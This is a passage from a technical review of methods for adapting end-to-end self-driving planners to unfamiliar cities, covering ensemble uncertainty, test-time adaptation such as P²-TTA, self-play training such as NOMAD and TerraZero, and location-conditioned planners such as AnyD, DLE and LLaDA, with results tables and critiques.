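| Single network | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
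| Ensemble, best score counts | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble, average score counts | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, worst score counts | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

Caution seems to matter more than the number of networks, because the optimistic rule in the second row also uses an ensemble and did worst at roundabouts. Even the most cautious rule failed there in 29 of 50 drives. Infractions per kilometre improved less consistently. On unusual turns, the averaging rule had a higher infraction rate than the single network, although the margins of error were wide.

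Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes per method that led to a crash and checked the uncertainty four seconds earlier. RIP's variance was a useful warning sign, but the single network's likelihood was not, so a network can assign a normal likelihood to its plan shortly before a crash.

The adaptive version, AdaRIP, queries an expert when the variance of the chosen path across its networks exceeds a threshold. The expert's path replaces the planned one and goes into a buffer, and the networks train on the buffer during the drive. This resembles DAgger, except that the expert provides a path only when the variance is above the threshold. On the tasks where RIP had done worst, success rose with the number of demonstrations.

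The expert in these tests was the simulator's driver, which can respond immediately, whereas a person who has been sitting idle may need several seconds. The researchers also acknowledge that AdaRIP is prone to forgetting and needs many demonstrations, and leave both problems to future work.

### Confidence as a training signal

If no expert is available, an algorithm can train a network to be more certain. For a yes-or-no output with probability $q$, uncertainty is the entropy

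$$H(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q).$$

For a choice between two options with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, the slope of the entropy with respect to $q$ is $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. This is negative for $q$ above one half, so reducing the entropy pushes 0.6 towards 1 and 0.4 towards 0. The update helps if the network already favours the correct option, but if it gives 60% to the wrong side of the road, the update strengthens the mistake.

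When a planner has many candidate paths, the entropy of their probabilities can overstate its uncertainty. Three nearly identical left turns with a probability of one third each have high entropy, even though they all go the same way. *Centaur* (2025) avoids this by grouping candidate paths by direction before calculating the entropy.

Training a planner to be more certain can also ruin it. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues tried this in their three unfamiliar places in Japan with Tent, a standard method that updates a network's normalisation parameters. Their planner generates paths at random, so they minimised the variance among its paths for one scene instead of entropy. A mild version, which made five small updates to a fresh copy of the planner for each scene, lowered the average sideways offset only from 19.7 m to 19.5 m.

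A stronger version carried its changes over from one scene to the next. One run, which started from the team's best existing planner, reduced the offset from 16.0 m to 3.4 m. But the average distance between its plans for different scenes also fell, from 105 m to 10 m, because the planner was producing nearly the same path everywhere, at almost 80 km/h.

### Checking predictions against what happens next

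*OEL-AD* (Jin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence only to decide when to learn. If the entropy of SparseDrive's candidate plans exceeds a threshold, the system takes the 35 road users that most influence the plan and compares their predicted positions with where it detects them a moment later. It uses the error to update perception and prediction. Since local drivers produce these movements, the error contains information about their habits.

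The gains were small. For a planner trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, the error three seconds ahead fell from 1.853 m to 1.836 m. For one trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, it fell from 1.429 m to 1.365 m. The updates were tiny, which limits how much they can help or harm. The detected positions come from the car's own perception network, so a detection error becomes a wrong training target.

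### P²-TTA step by step

P²-TTA, which *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* introduced in November 2026, combines confidence in perception with a check on the car's own movement. Its loss at time $t$ is

$$L_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(q_{t,i}(\theta)\big) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \hat p_t(\theta) - p_t \big\rVert^2.$$

The $q_{t,i}$ are the probabilities that the perception network gives to its detections. $\hat p_t$ is where the planner, given the previous camera frame, expects the car to be now, and $p_t$ is where the car actually is. The weight $\lambda$ is 1. For each new frame, the algorithm works as follows:

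1. It runs the previous frame through the planner again with the current parameters and calculates the loss.
2. It takes one gradient step on the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of selected normalisation layers, which turn a feature $x$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ into $\gamma(x-\mu)/\sigma + \beta$. All other parameters stay fixed.
3. It clips each changed parameter to within 0.005 of a running average of its earlier values.
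4. It runs the previous frame once more. If the position error has fallen, it keeps the update, and otherwise it restores the old parameters.
5. It moves the running average a fifth of the way towards the resulting parameters, which the planner then uses for its next plan.

An update takes 19.9 milliseconds on average across six planners. The paper reports that it changes 0.11% of the parameters, but the paper's own counts give about 0.011%. For SparseDrive, an update changes 7,680 of 86 million parameters.

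The clipping limits how fast the parameters drift, but not how far. Each update can move the running average by at most a fifth of 0.005, or 0.001. That allows a drift of about 0.04 over 35 frames, but 7.2 over an hour at two updates a second, which is a large change for scale parameters that normally start training at 1. The paper acknowledges that the clipping doesn't keep parameters near their original values. Its nuScenes tests avoid the problem by resetting the planner at the start of every scene, or about every 20 seconds.

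Tests with heavy image noise suggest that both parts of the loss matter. With the position check alone, the planner UniAD recovered 20% of its lost accuracy, but its collision rate rose slightly. With perception entropy alone, it reversed 19% of the increase in collisions but recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. With both, it recovered 30% of the lost accuracy and reversed 35% of the increase in collisions. Removing the accept-or-restore step made the collision rate slightly higher than with no adaptation.

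### From Boston to Singapore with P²-TTA

The cross-city test used SparseDrive trained only on Boston recordings. In Boston its average L2 error was 0.61 m and its collision rate was 0.01%.

| Singapore district | L2 before | L2 after | Loss recovered | Still above Boston | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 9.9% | 0.64 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
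| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 35.6% | 0.29 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 21.3% | 0.37 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The recovery rate is the reduction in error divided by the extra error that the move caused:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}}{E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{Boston}}}.$$

For One-North this gives $(1.06-0.90)/(1.06-0.61) = 35.6\%$. Between 64% and 90% of the extra error remains, and the district with the most extra error had the smallest share of it removed. The formula uses Boston's error as the target, although Singapore's streets might be harder for any planner. Harder streets probably aren't the main reason for the remaining error, because ordinary fine-tuning with local labels brought SparseDrive's error in Singapore below 0.61 m in the RoCA experiments.

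A little of the gain may be unrelated to the change of city, because P²-TTA also lowered the L2 error of five planners by 1.9% on average on nuScenes images without added noise. The reductions in the three districts were 5% to 15%.

The collision rate fell from 1.15% to 0.29% in Singapore scenes with strong interaction between road users. These scenes make up less than 5% of the Singapore test data, so two or three plans may account for the change.

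The test also used information that a self-driving car wouldn't have. A human was driving in the Singapore recordings, so $p_t$ is where a competent local driver chose to go, and it works as a label that arrives half a second late. If the planner predicts 5 m of movement in that time and the human moves 4 m, the loss is 1 m² and the update shifts the planner toward lower speeds. If the planner controls the car, the car moves about 5 m as planned. The loss is then close to zero because it mostly measures how well the car follows its own plans, and it gives no information about local speeds.

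The Singapore result is therefore better evidence for learning while a safety driver is driving than for learning while the policy is driving. OEL-AD uses the movements of other road users, which remain informative in both cases.

Some closed-loop evidence supports P²-TTA, but it doesn't come from a new city. On ten Bench2Drive routes with heavy image noise, the method raised the driving score of all five planners tested. TransFuser++, for example, had collisions on four routes instead of seven. Where the researchers tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best adapted score, which biases the results in the method's favor.

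### Confident, consistent and on the wrong side

Suppose a policy trained in Boston turns onto an ordinary two-way street in Singapore and heads for the right-hand lane, which carries oncoming traffic there. None of the car's signals shows a problem until a vehicle comes the other way. The models in an ensemble trained in Boston agree on this path, so AdaRIP doesn't request help. The perception network detects the lanes and vehicles with confidence. The car goes where the planner predicted, so the position check finds no error either.

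Even then, the signals may lead to the wrong update. OEL-AD would detect that oncoming cars were not where it had predicted, and it might get better at predicting other drivers. But nothing in its loss would train the car itself to move to the left.

The P²-TTA paper partly anticipates this objection. It gives a reason for adding the position check, which is that confidence doesn't guarantee a correct reading of the scene. It also describes the accept-or-restore step as a stand-in that doesn't directly evaluate collision safety. Neither point addresses a change in traffic rules, which the policy can't adapt to without a human example, a penalty or the rule itself.

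### Validating a policy that changes

Open-loop tests can't show how an update affects the rest of a drive. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly updated two planners on groups of nuPlan scenes and compared each result with the original planner. In all 12 runs with PlanTF, the final version had a lower closed-loop score than the original, but in six of those runs it also had a lower open-loop error. A release check based on open-loop error would have approved those six final versions.

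Results in individual scenarios also changed more than the average scores did. In the main PlanTF runs, a single update reversed the pass-or-fail result in 26% to 29% of scenarios outside the group used for that update, while the overall pass rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since two training runs that differed only in their random seed also disagreed on some scenarios.

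The order of the data also mattered, and a car that learns on the road can't choose that order. Updating on the group of scenes labelled "stationary" last cut the other planner's closed-loop score from 0.79 to 0.32. When those scenes came earlier, the next update largely reversed the drop.

These updates ran offline for thousands of gradient steps per group, so they don't show that P²-TTA's much smaller changes would do similar harm. Updates also don't always make closed-loop driving worse. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trained a planner on mistakes from its own closed-loop drives, and the planner kept its strong general performance after five rounds. Engineers could test the planner after each round before using it, which they can't do when a model updates during a drive.

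The practical obstacle to validating a policy that updates while it drives is the number of tests required. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one drive in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 drives without a failure. Strictly, that result applies only to the parameters they tested. P²-TTA can produce new parameters with every frame, and two cars that start with the same parameters will have different ones after driving down different streets. Checking the previous frame takes milliseconds, but it covers only one situation, which has already passed.

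A UN forum adopted common rules for automated driving in June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Regulation No. 185. According to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, manufacturers must run credible tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads before release, and keep monitoring performance afterwards. This evidence is much easier to interpret if the software stays the same between tests.

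Li, Mao and colleagues recommend judging an update by its closed-loop results, always comparing it with the version in service, and counting the scenarios it newly fails. A company can follow this advice if the car only detects unfamiliar scenes and does not change its own parameters. When disagreement is high, the car would slow down, hand over control or save the scene. Engineers would train and test one new version for the whole fleet, so the improvement would arrive days or weeks later.

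## Self-play in a simulator of the new city

A company with a detailed map of a new city can train its driving policy in a simulation of that city before the first car arrives. Recordings of local driving show which situations arise there and what a competent driver does in them. Without recordings, a map, speed limits and an estimate of traffic density are enough to generate plausible situations. The policy can then learn what to do in them through reinforcement learning, as long as the simulator also contains other drivers. In self-play, those drivers are copies of the policy.

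In the earlier definition of a place, the map supplies $m$, and the speed limits and density supply a rough version of the starting traffic $s_0$. None of this data describes the behaviour of local drivers, $b$, so self-play uses the policy's own behaviour instead. The rules $k$ matter only to the extent that the map and the reward include them.

### How NOMAD works

Wang and colleagues built a method called NOMAD around this idea. Their main experiment moved a policy from Boston to Singapore in five steps:

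1. Behaviour cloning trains a source policy $\pi^0$ on 3,200 nine-second scenarios from Boston. The policy receives the car's speed and goal, along with nearby vehicles, lanes and road edges. Ten times a second, it outputs a change in position and heading.
2. For each piece of Singapore map, a generator draws a traffic density at random from an estimated distribution. It multiplies this by the total length of the lanes to get the number of moving cars.
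3. The generator places the cars on random lanes, facing along the lane and a safe distance apart. Their speeds average 85% of the limit, and each car gets a goal further along the lanes, roughly nine seconds away at its starting speed.
4. One shared policy, which starts as a copy of $\pi^0$, drives all the moving cars. The reward has only the three terms described earlier, for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road.
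5. PPO updates the shared policy from every car's experience, while a penalty discourages it from departing too far from $\pi^0$.

The policy practised on 25,600 scenes, eight for each of 3,200 pieces of map. Training took 72 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 chips and ran for one billion steps, or about three years of driving for one car at ten steps a second.

NOMAD does not imitate Singapore drivers, but the experiment did use some statistics from local recordings, including the fitted densities mentioned earlier. The maps did not include speed limits, so Wang and colleagues used the highest starting speed recorded on each piece of map as the limit. A company could get the same information from traffic sensors and posted limits.

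The generated traffic is crude. In a typical generated scene, the average distance from a car to its nearest neighbour is 124 m, compared with 27 m in the recorded test scenes. Nearly all the generated cars start in motion, while half the cars in a typical recorded scene are standing still. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of scene apart almost perfectly, so the generated traffic was not a copy of the test traffic. Both kinds of scene have little traffic, with a median of four vehicles in the generated scenes and three in the recorded ones, over about 10 km of lanes.

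### What the KL penalty preserves

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^0(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\Big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

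$J_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO objective, $H$ is the number of steps in a drive, and the weight $\lambda$ is 0.08. The divergence gets large when the new policy gives very little probability to an action that $\pi^0$ would probably take.

Suppose $\pi^0$ gives keeping right a probability of 90% and keeping left 10%. Reversing these figures produces a divergence of 1.76 and, after weighting, a penalty of 0.14. Cutting the probability of keeping right to 0.1% raises the penalty to 0.47. The policy can therefore change sides if this prevents enough collisions and missed goals, but the penalty makes it costly to rule out the old side altogether. (The penalty isn't directly comparable with the reward, because PPO rescales the advantages.)

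The penalty preserves whatever the Boston policy did often, including useful general habits, such as choosing ordinary speeds, and habits that are right only in Boston. The reward can correct a Boston habit that causes collisions, puts the car off the road or keeps it from its goal. But it has no term for the following distance that Singapore drivers expect, so training is unlikely to change the distance the policy learned in Boston.

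### From Boston to Singapore with NOMAD

These are the closed-loop results in Singapore:

| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19.45% | 0.615 |
| Cloned from Boston drivers ($\pi^0$) | 42.25% | 0.680 |
| Cloned from Singapore drivers | 55.49% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87.28–94.27% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human drives, converted to the policy's actions | 88.26% | 0.806 |

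NOMAD has a range of results because Wang and colleagues saved many versions during training and kept those that no other version beat on both success and realism. The versions with the highest success had slightly lower realism. The researchers chose which versions to keep using the test scenes, which could have inflated the results, but success was about the same on another 800 scenes. The human drives miss some goals because converting them rounds each movement to one of a fixed set of steps.

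The imitation baseline is weak. Even a policy cloned from 3,200 scenarios of local driving fails almost half the time, so these results don't show that NOMAD would beat a planner trained on a large collection of Singapore recordings.

The failures show what the policy learned. Each figure is a percentage of all drives, and a drive that both left the road and had a collision counts in both rows.

| Failed drives | Boston to Singapore, $\pi^0$ | Boston to Singapore, NOMAD | Singapore to Boston, $\pi^0$ | Singapore to Boston, NOMAD |
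|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 36.0 | 0.9 | 26.9 | 2.4 |
| Had a collision | 3.9 | 0.7 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| Only ran out of time | 20.5 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 9.7 |
| All failures | 57.7 | 7.7 | 63.3 | 13.6 |

In Singapore, NOMAD mostly learned to stay on the road. The map component of its realism score rose from about 0.55 to more than 0.87 during training, as the cars' positions on the road became more like those of human drivers. The component for speed and acceleration fell from about 0.51 to 0.42, so that part of their driving became less human despite the KL penalty.

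The simulator lets a car continue towards its goal after it collides or leaves the road. Some successful drives may therefore include crashes that the table of failures would leave out.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Without the cloned policy as a starting point and anchor, self-play on the Singapore map reached 99% success, but realism levelled off between about 0.65 and 0.70. The three-term reward doesn't specify how to accelerate or where to position the car in a lane, so the policy has to learn those habits from human driving. A smaller KL weight also raised success and lowered realism, but to a lesser degree.

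Self-play in the wrong city helped much less. When Wang and colleagues ran self-play only on Boston scenes, the policy did better in Singapore than $\pi^0$ but fell far short of NOMAD, which had practised on the same road network used in the test. This is a fair test for a company that has a map of the whole city, but it is less informative about streets that have changed since they were mapped.

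Local demonstrations added little. A policy that cloned 3,200 Singapore scenarios and then practised on both generated and recorded scenes was only modestly better than NOMAD. However, the traffic was quiet, so there was little local behaviour to learn from the recordings.

The density estimate does not have to be precise either. Moderate errors barely changed the results, while large ones clearly reduced success. Density affects only how many cars the generator places, and each scene draws its own value, so the policy already practises with a range of densities.

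### Other cars at the wheel

In the main test, one policy controls every moving vehicle, so two cars that meet at a narrow gap may avoid a crash only because they learned the same habit about who goes first. Wang and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

They first mixed cars driven by policies from five separate training runs. The version with the highest success rate in Singapore succeeded 94.3% of the time both among its own copies and among cars from the other runs, and the two rates were similarly close for the other versions. The runs hadn't developed driving conventions that only their own copies could follow. The researchers think they stayed compatible because each was anchored to a human-like cloned policy. A human driver in Singapore could still behave quite differently from all five.

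The researchers then let NOMAD control one car while the others repeated their recorded paths. NOMAD's success fell and its realism rose, and it still did much better than $\pi^0$. Replayed cars can't make room for another car, so the test itself may explain some of the drop in success. Neither check used unfamiliar drivers who react to the car NOMAD controls, the condition that exposed overfitting to training opponents in BehaviorBench.

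### Mirroring the map

Mirroring Singapore's map turns it into a city that drives on the right. If the driving side were the main problem, a policy trained on Boston should do much better on the mirrored map than on the original.

| Cloned policy | Success at home | Success in the other city | Success in the other city, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.77% | 42.25% | 43.96% |
| Singapore | 55.49% | 36.67% | 38.20% |

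Mirroring recovered less than 2 of the 13.5 points that the Boston policy lost, and a similar amount for transfer in the other direction. Realism fell slightly. NOMAD also helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, where traffic drives on the right in both cities, so road geometry probably accounts for more of the measured loss than the driving side does.

The test could miss a serious problem with the driving side. Both policies fail in more than 44% of drives at home, for reasons that mirroring can't fix. With only three vehicles on 10 km of lanes, a car on the wrong side will seldom meet another. The simulator doesn't count driving on the wrong side as leaving the road, so the drive fails only if the car also misses its goal.

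In one scene, two cars driven by the Boston policy approached each other on a Singapore street, both drifted to the right, and they collided head-on after 3.3 seconds. With NOMAD, both cars kept left and reached their goals.

### Self-play without the target map

A policy may not need the target city's map if its training is varied enough. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple without human driving data, in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The simulator used eight synthetic maps with 136 km of lanes in total, which it randomly stretched, skewed and reflected. It also gave each driver its own reward weights, so some drivers were cautious, some ran red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic.

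One training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single eight-GPU machine. The policy then scored 93.8 on nuPlan, compared with about 92 for the best earlier planner. The benchmark includes both left- and right-hand traffic, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't give separate scores for each city. The policy had probably practised driving on both sides of the road, because reflecting a map also switches its driving side.

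Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, developed a similar approach at the company Applied Intuition with real maps and more varied traffic. In each scene, the simulator places cars at random on the lanes and assigns them goals further along. It varies their size, reward weights, steering and acceleration, and hides the goal from 30% of them, so that they have to follow the road without it. It then adds road users that follow fixed rules:

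- IDM cars with default, assertive or cautious settings, which may change during a scene.
- Cars that use a planner similar to PDM.
- Parked and crashed vehicles, roadworks and stray obstacles.
- Pedestrians who use crossings or walk out between them.

Each traffic light changes independently of the others. These additions keep the policy from practising only with copies of itself. The resulting planner scored 94.19 on nuPlan, just above GIGAFLOW. The planner had trained on nuPlan's maps, and nuPlan's simulated traffic also follows the IDM, so the score doesn't measure how well the planner adapts to a new place.

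In a separate transfer test, Wu and colleagues trained five policies, each on a different set of maps: Waymo's, all of nuPlan's, nuPlan's three American cities, Las Vegas alone, and five synthetic CARLA towns. They tested each policy in five places without further training. The choice of training maps made little difference. Average realism ranged from 0.720 for the CARLA policy to 0.731 for the Waymo policy, and an average safety score ranged from 0.722 to 0.740. Realism varied far more between test locations, averaging 0.684 in Boston and 0.760 in Pittsburgh.

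The policy trained only on American maps scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, and the policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. Each score comes from about 100 scenes. In the NOMAD study, the realism of human driving differed by 0.002 to 0.005 between two sets of 800 scenes from the same city. The 0.001 difference between the policies is smaller than that, so the test found no loss but can't rule out a small one.

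### Why one policy keeps to the wrong side

Wu and colleagues argue that a policy that had memorised right-hand traffic would collapse in Singapore. However, the realism score might not show this failure, because it measures distance to the road edge but not the lane's direction. NOMAD's cloned Boston policy drifted into oncoming lanes in Singapore, yet its realism there was only 0.02 lower than that of the policy cloned from Singapore drivers.

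Their safety score is better evidence because it is the lowest of four measures, one of which is driving in the correct direction. The five policies averaged 0.833 in Singapore, among the highest of any city, so the American-trained policies probably did keep left.

Both studies start the cars in recorded positions, normally in the correct lane, and give the policy a goal, so these hints can't explain the difference. Three other explanations are possible.

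Map variety seems unlikely to decide how well a policy transfers. Wu and colleagues had far more maps than the 3,200 scenarios used to train NOMAD's cloned policy, but even their policy trained on five synthetic towns transferred well. The reported averages imply that this policy and the Las Vegas policy each scored about 0.73 for realism in Singapore.

A policy that observes lane direction can handle both driving sides with a single rule, which is to use the lanes that point the way it is going. TerraZero gives the policy the direction of each nearby lane. NOMAD's input seems to include it too, since Wang and colleagues had to handle lane orientation when they mirrored the map.

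**The absence of demonstrations**, together with the reward that replaces them, probably matters more. In recordings from Boston, "keep right" and "follow the lane's direction" nearly always lead to the same action, so cloning does little to favor the second rule over the first. TerraZero subtracts reward whenever a car's heading differs from its lane's direction, so a car that explores the wrong lane immediately gets feedback tied to lane direction. A cloned policy has few examples of that mistake to learn from because the human drivers hardly ever made it.

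This would also help explain why self-play in Boston transferred poorly for NOMAD. NOMAD's reward has no term for lane direction, and the KL penalty kept the policy close to how it drove in Boston. Wu and colleagues instead credit the random variation in vehicle handling and reward weights, but they didn't test the policy without that variation. The most useful experiment, which neither study ran, would train policies from scratch on Boston maps, with and without the lane-direction term, and test both in Singapore.

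### What a map leaves out

*Pictura* (2026) notes that these policies take as input a complete list of nearby vehicles, which hardly any on-board sensors can supply. GIGAFLOW adds some noise and hides some objects, but a policy trained with perfect information may still pull out too readily when a parked van blocks the view. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead trains policies on simple simulated camera views. It uses a version of DAgger because reinforcement learning would need too much experience to train such large networks.

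NOMAD also simplifies the car's motion, allowing it to move up to 2 m in any direction, even sideways, within a tenth of a second. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, ran into a problem with simplified motion when they trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them. Their first policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator with more realistic vehicle dynamics, because they steered too much or too little. The policies could drive there only after training included hidden variations of up to 10% in how strongly the car responded.

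The maps NOMAD used didn't mark kerbside parking, so the generator couldn't put parked cars where they usually stand. In the tests, the policy was sometimes too cautious to get past a row of parked cars in time.

Local courtesy is harder to add to a simulator, because a map may show who has priority but not how drivers act on it. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and one arriving from a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. The reward included no term for yielding, and either car could prevent a crash by giving way. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39% of cases.

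The policy also sometimes ran red lights by crossing the stop line in the oncoming lane, because the simulator penalised a car only for crossing it in its own lane. These networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and drove much worse on standard tests, and longer training might improve them. But a policy that practises only with copies of itself can't learn which of several workable customs a city's drivers follow.

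None of these simulators models informal signals such as horns or hand gestures, so a policy trained in them can't learn that a short beep means "go ahead" in one city and "get out of the way" in another.

Recordings of human driving can supply some of these habits. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards self-play policies for driving like a large model trained on recorded traffic. In Wu and colleagues' comparison on Waymo scenes, SPACeR scored 0.741 for vehicle realism, and TerraZero, which uses a detailed reward and no human data, scored 0.740. A detailed reward can therefore match a human reference on this measure, which covers only how vehicles move.

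Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, needed only 30 minutes of human driving to keep a self-play policy close to human conventions. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. A company could record 30 minutes of driving in a new city in an afternoon and use it to keep the policy close to local conventions instead of Boston's. But half an hour would contain few difficult merges, so the policy might learn the usual following distance much better than who gives way.

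## Giving a policy the location, traffic rules and local driving style

A policy can drive correctly in both Boston and Singapore, even on streets that look the same, if it receives the city as an extra input $g$, giving $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, g)$. PEARL's latent variable $z$ works in a similar way, but the car has to estimate $z$ from recent traffic, whereas it can look up $g$ from its position before it encounters any local drivers.

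### A code for each city

*Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presented AnyD, an early system of this kind. AnyD takes a front camera image, the car's speed, a navigation command (left, straight on or right) and a number identifying the city, and predicts five positions for the car over the next 2.5 seconds. It learned by imitating recorded driving in ten American cities and Singapore.

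An image network first turns the picture into 512 feature maps, each of which responds to certain visual patterns. Each city has its own row of 512 trainable numbers. An attention module combines that row with a summary of the picture and calculates how much each feature map should count:

$$F_g = \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{3} \alpha_h\, w_h\Big) \otimes F.$$

$F$ contains the feature maps. The module has three parallel parts, called heads, and each produces a set of 512 weights, $w_h$. $\alpha_h$ sets how much each head counts, and $\otimes$ multiplies every feature map by its weight. The planning part computes the path from $F_g$. Given the same picture, AnyD emphasised objects in the middle and on the right with the Boston code, and the left with the Singapore code.

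The cities share everything except their rows, so a city with few recordings benefits from the other cities' recordings. The location module adds about 0.1 million parameters to a network of 24.1 million. Training adds two loss terms. One makes the path for the correct navigation command closer to the human's path than the paths for the other commands are. The other makes scenes from the same city use similar head weights.

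| Version | Average displacement error over 11 cities |
|---|---|
| Planner without location | 1.16 m |
| City code simply appended to the features | 1.14 m |
| City code with the attention module | 1.09 m |
| Attention module and additional loss terms | 1.05 m |

The attention module therefore accounts for an improvement of about 6%, less than half of the 14% the paper reports over earlier planners. In Singapore, the only test city with left-hand traffic, AnyD lowered the error from 1.10 m to 1.03 m. Two older planners that were not given the location had errors of 1.01 m and 1.02 m there. The test is open-loop and starts each plan in the correct lane, so it can hardly measure the main benefit of giving a planner the city.

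Zhu and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in three CARLA towns. They switched one town to driving on the left and gave another faster traffic, smaller gaps and pedestrians who step into the road. AnyD succeeded on 36% of drives and completed 69% of each route, compared with 29% and 50% for an older planner without location input. But the older planner has a different design, so the location input may not explain the whole difference.

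### Local memory stored in the map

A city code treats a quiet suburb and a busy market street alike. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Local-Enhancement Planner for Large-Scale Autonomous Driving*, propose attaching local information to points on the map instead. Their planner, DLE, has a base policy that works anywhere and a regional component that changes the policy's input:

$$x = x^v W_0 + \sum_j \sigma\, x^r_j\, W_1.$$

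$x^v$ describes the surrounding vehicles, and each $x^r_j$ contains features of a nearby point on the map. $W_0$ and $W_1$ are trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear layer. When the car leaves a region, the planner drops the second term, which is the regional one, and goes back to the base policy. Training switches the regional term off in a random half of drives, so the policy learns to drive with and without it.

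The test used two simulated regions where another vehicle may merge in front of the car. In region 1 that vehicle usually stays in its own lane, and in region 2 it is more likely to merge. Performance is the average reward relative to a large model that has a separate expert policy for each region.

| Policy | Tested in | Relative performance | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate expert for each region | Both | 1.00 | 0% |
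| Trained in region 1 | Region 2 | 0.41 | 72% |
| Trained in region 2 | Region 1 | 0.81 | 0% |
| Trained in both, without location | Both | 0.91 | 6% |
| DLE | Both | 0.99 | 0% |

The policy from region 1 drives as if other vehicles will stay in their lanes, which is dangerous in region 2, while the policy from region 2 is merely too cautious in region 1. DLE avoids both problems with half the parameters of the two-expert model. Each policy drove in only 100 tests, so one that had no collisions could still have a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

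DLE had trained in both regions, so the test doesn't show what it would do in a third. The regions' roads also have different shapes, and the paper's formula for the map features uses only the positions of points along the lanes. DLE may therefore have distinguished the regions by the shape of their roads, without storing anything about their drivers. The policy without location couldn't do this because it received only the positions of vehicles relative to their lanes.

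### Conflicts between regions

*Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published in *Communications in Transportation Research*, describes a later version that makes the stored information explicit. A network compresses recorded pieces of driving into a few numbers, and the map stores a histogram of these numbers for each location. The planner looks up the histogram as the car arrives, and the car's parameters never change on the road.

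Deng and colleagues justify this design by arguing that fine-tuning suits a model that has to specialise in part of what it already does. Driving in Boston is not a special case of driving in Singapore, so an update that improves driving in one city can make it worse in the other. Systems of hand-written rules have a similar problem, because engineers must check each new rule against the existing ones. Going from 100 rules to 200 increases the number of pairs to check from 4,950 to 19,900.

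The argument is strong against a single policy that can't identify its location. It is weaker against AnyD. The paper lists AnyD among methods that need several sets of parameters, but AnyD adds only one row of numbers per city. Written rules also don't conflict if each applies only in its own region.

The closed-loop test used four locations in one CARLA town, each with its own fixed traffic style. "Safety" is the percentage of drives without a collision.

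| Planner | Relative size | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained at all four locations | 1 | 82.84 | 87.70 |
| Larger PPO, trained at all four locations | 4 | 90.69 | 92.42 |
| One expert per location | 4 | 89.71 | 93.68 |
| DLE without regional memory | about 1 | 90.20 | 92.50 |
| DLE | about 1 | 92.14 | 93.51 |

Most of DLE's advantage over the small PPO planner remains without the regional memory, so it probably comes from how DLE represents roads and vehicles. The version without memory also lacks a training term that ties the representation to recorded trajectories. Removing only that term lowered safety to 89.33, slightly below the version that lacked both, so the memory's own contribution to safety is small at best.

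Deng and colleagues also drove a real car around an industrial district. The safety driver had to intervene seven times with the baseline planner and once with DLE. Judging from the reported distances per intervention, each planner covered only about 4.2 km, or two laps of the longer test loop. The result is encouraging, but the test was so short that a few parked vans could change it.

### Reading the local traffic code

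Recordings are a slow way to learn a rule that a city has already published. LLaDA, a system from Nvidia that Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, reads the local drivers' handbook instead. It works in text and needs no training:

1. The system receives the planned manoeuvre, a description of the scene and anything unexpected, such as another driver honking.
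2. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, and a search finds the paragraphs of the handbook that contain them.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the plan to comply with those paragraphs.
4. If a self-driving car is using the system, its planner turns the new text into a path.

For example, a driver from San Francisco plans to turn right at a red light in New York City. LLaDA finds the New York rule and changes the plan to waiting unless a sign permits the turn. LLaDA did less well when an emergency vehicle approached on a German motorway, where its new plan was to move to the right. The paper notes that having everyone pull over to the right is the American rule. In slow traffic in Germany, drivers in the left lane must move left to open a corridor.

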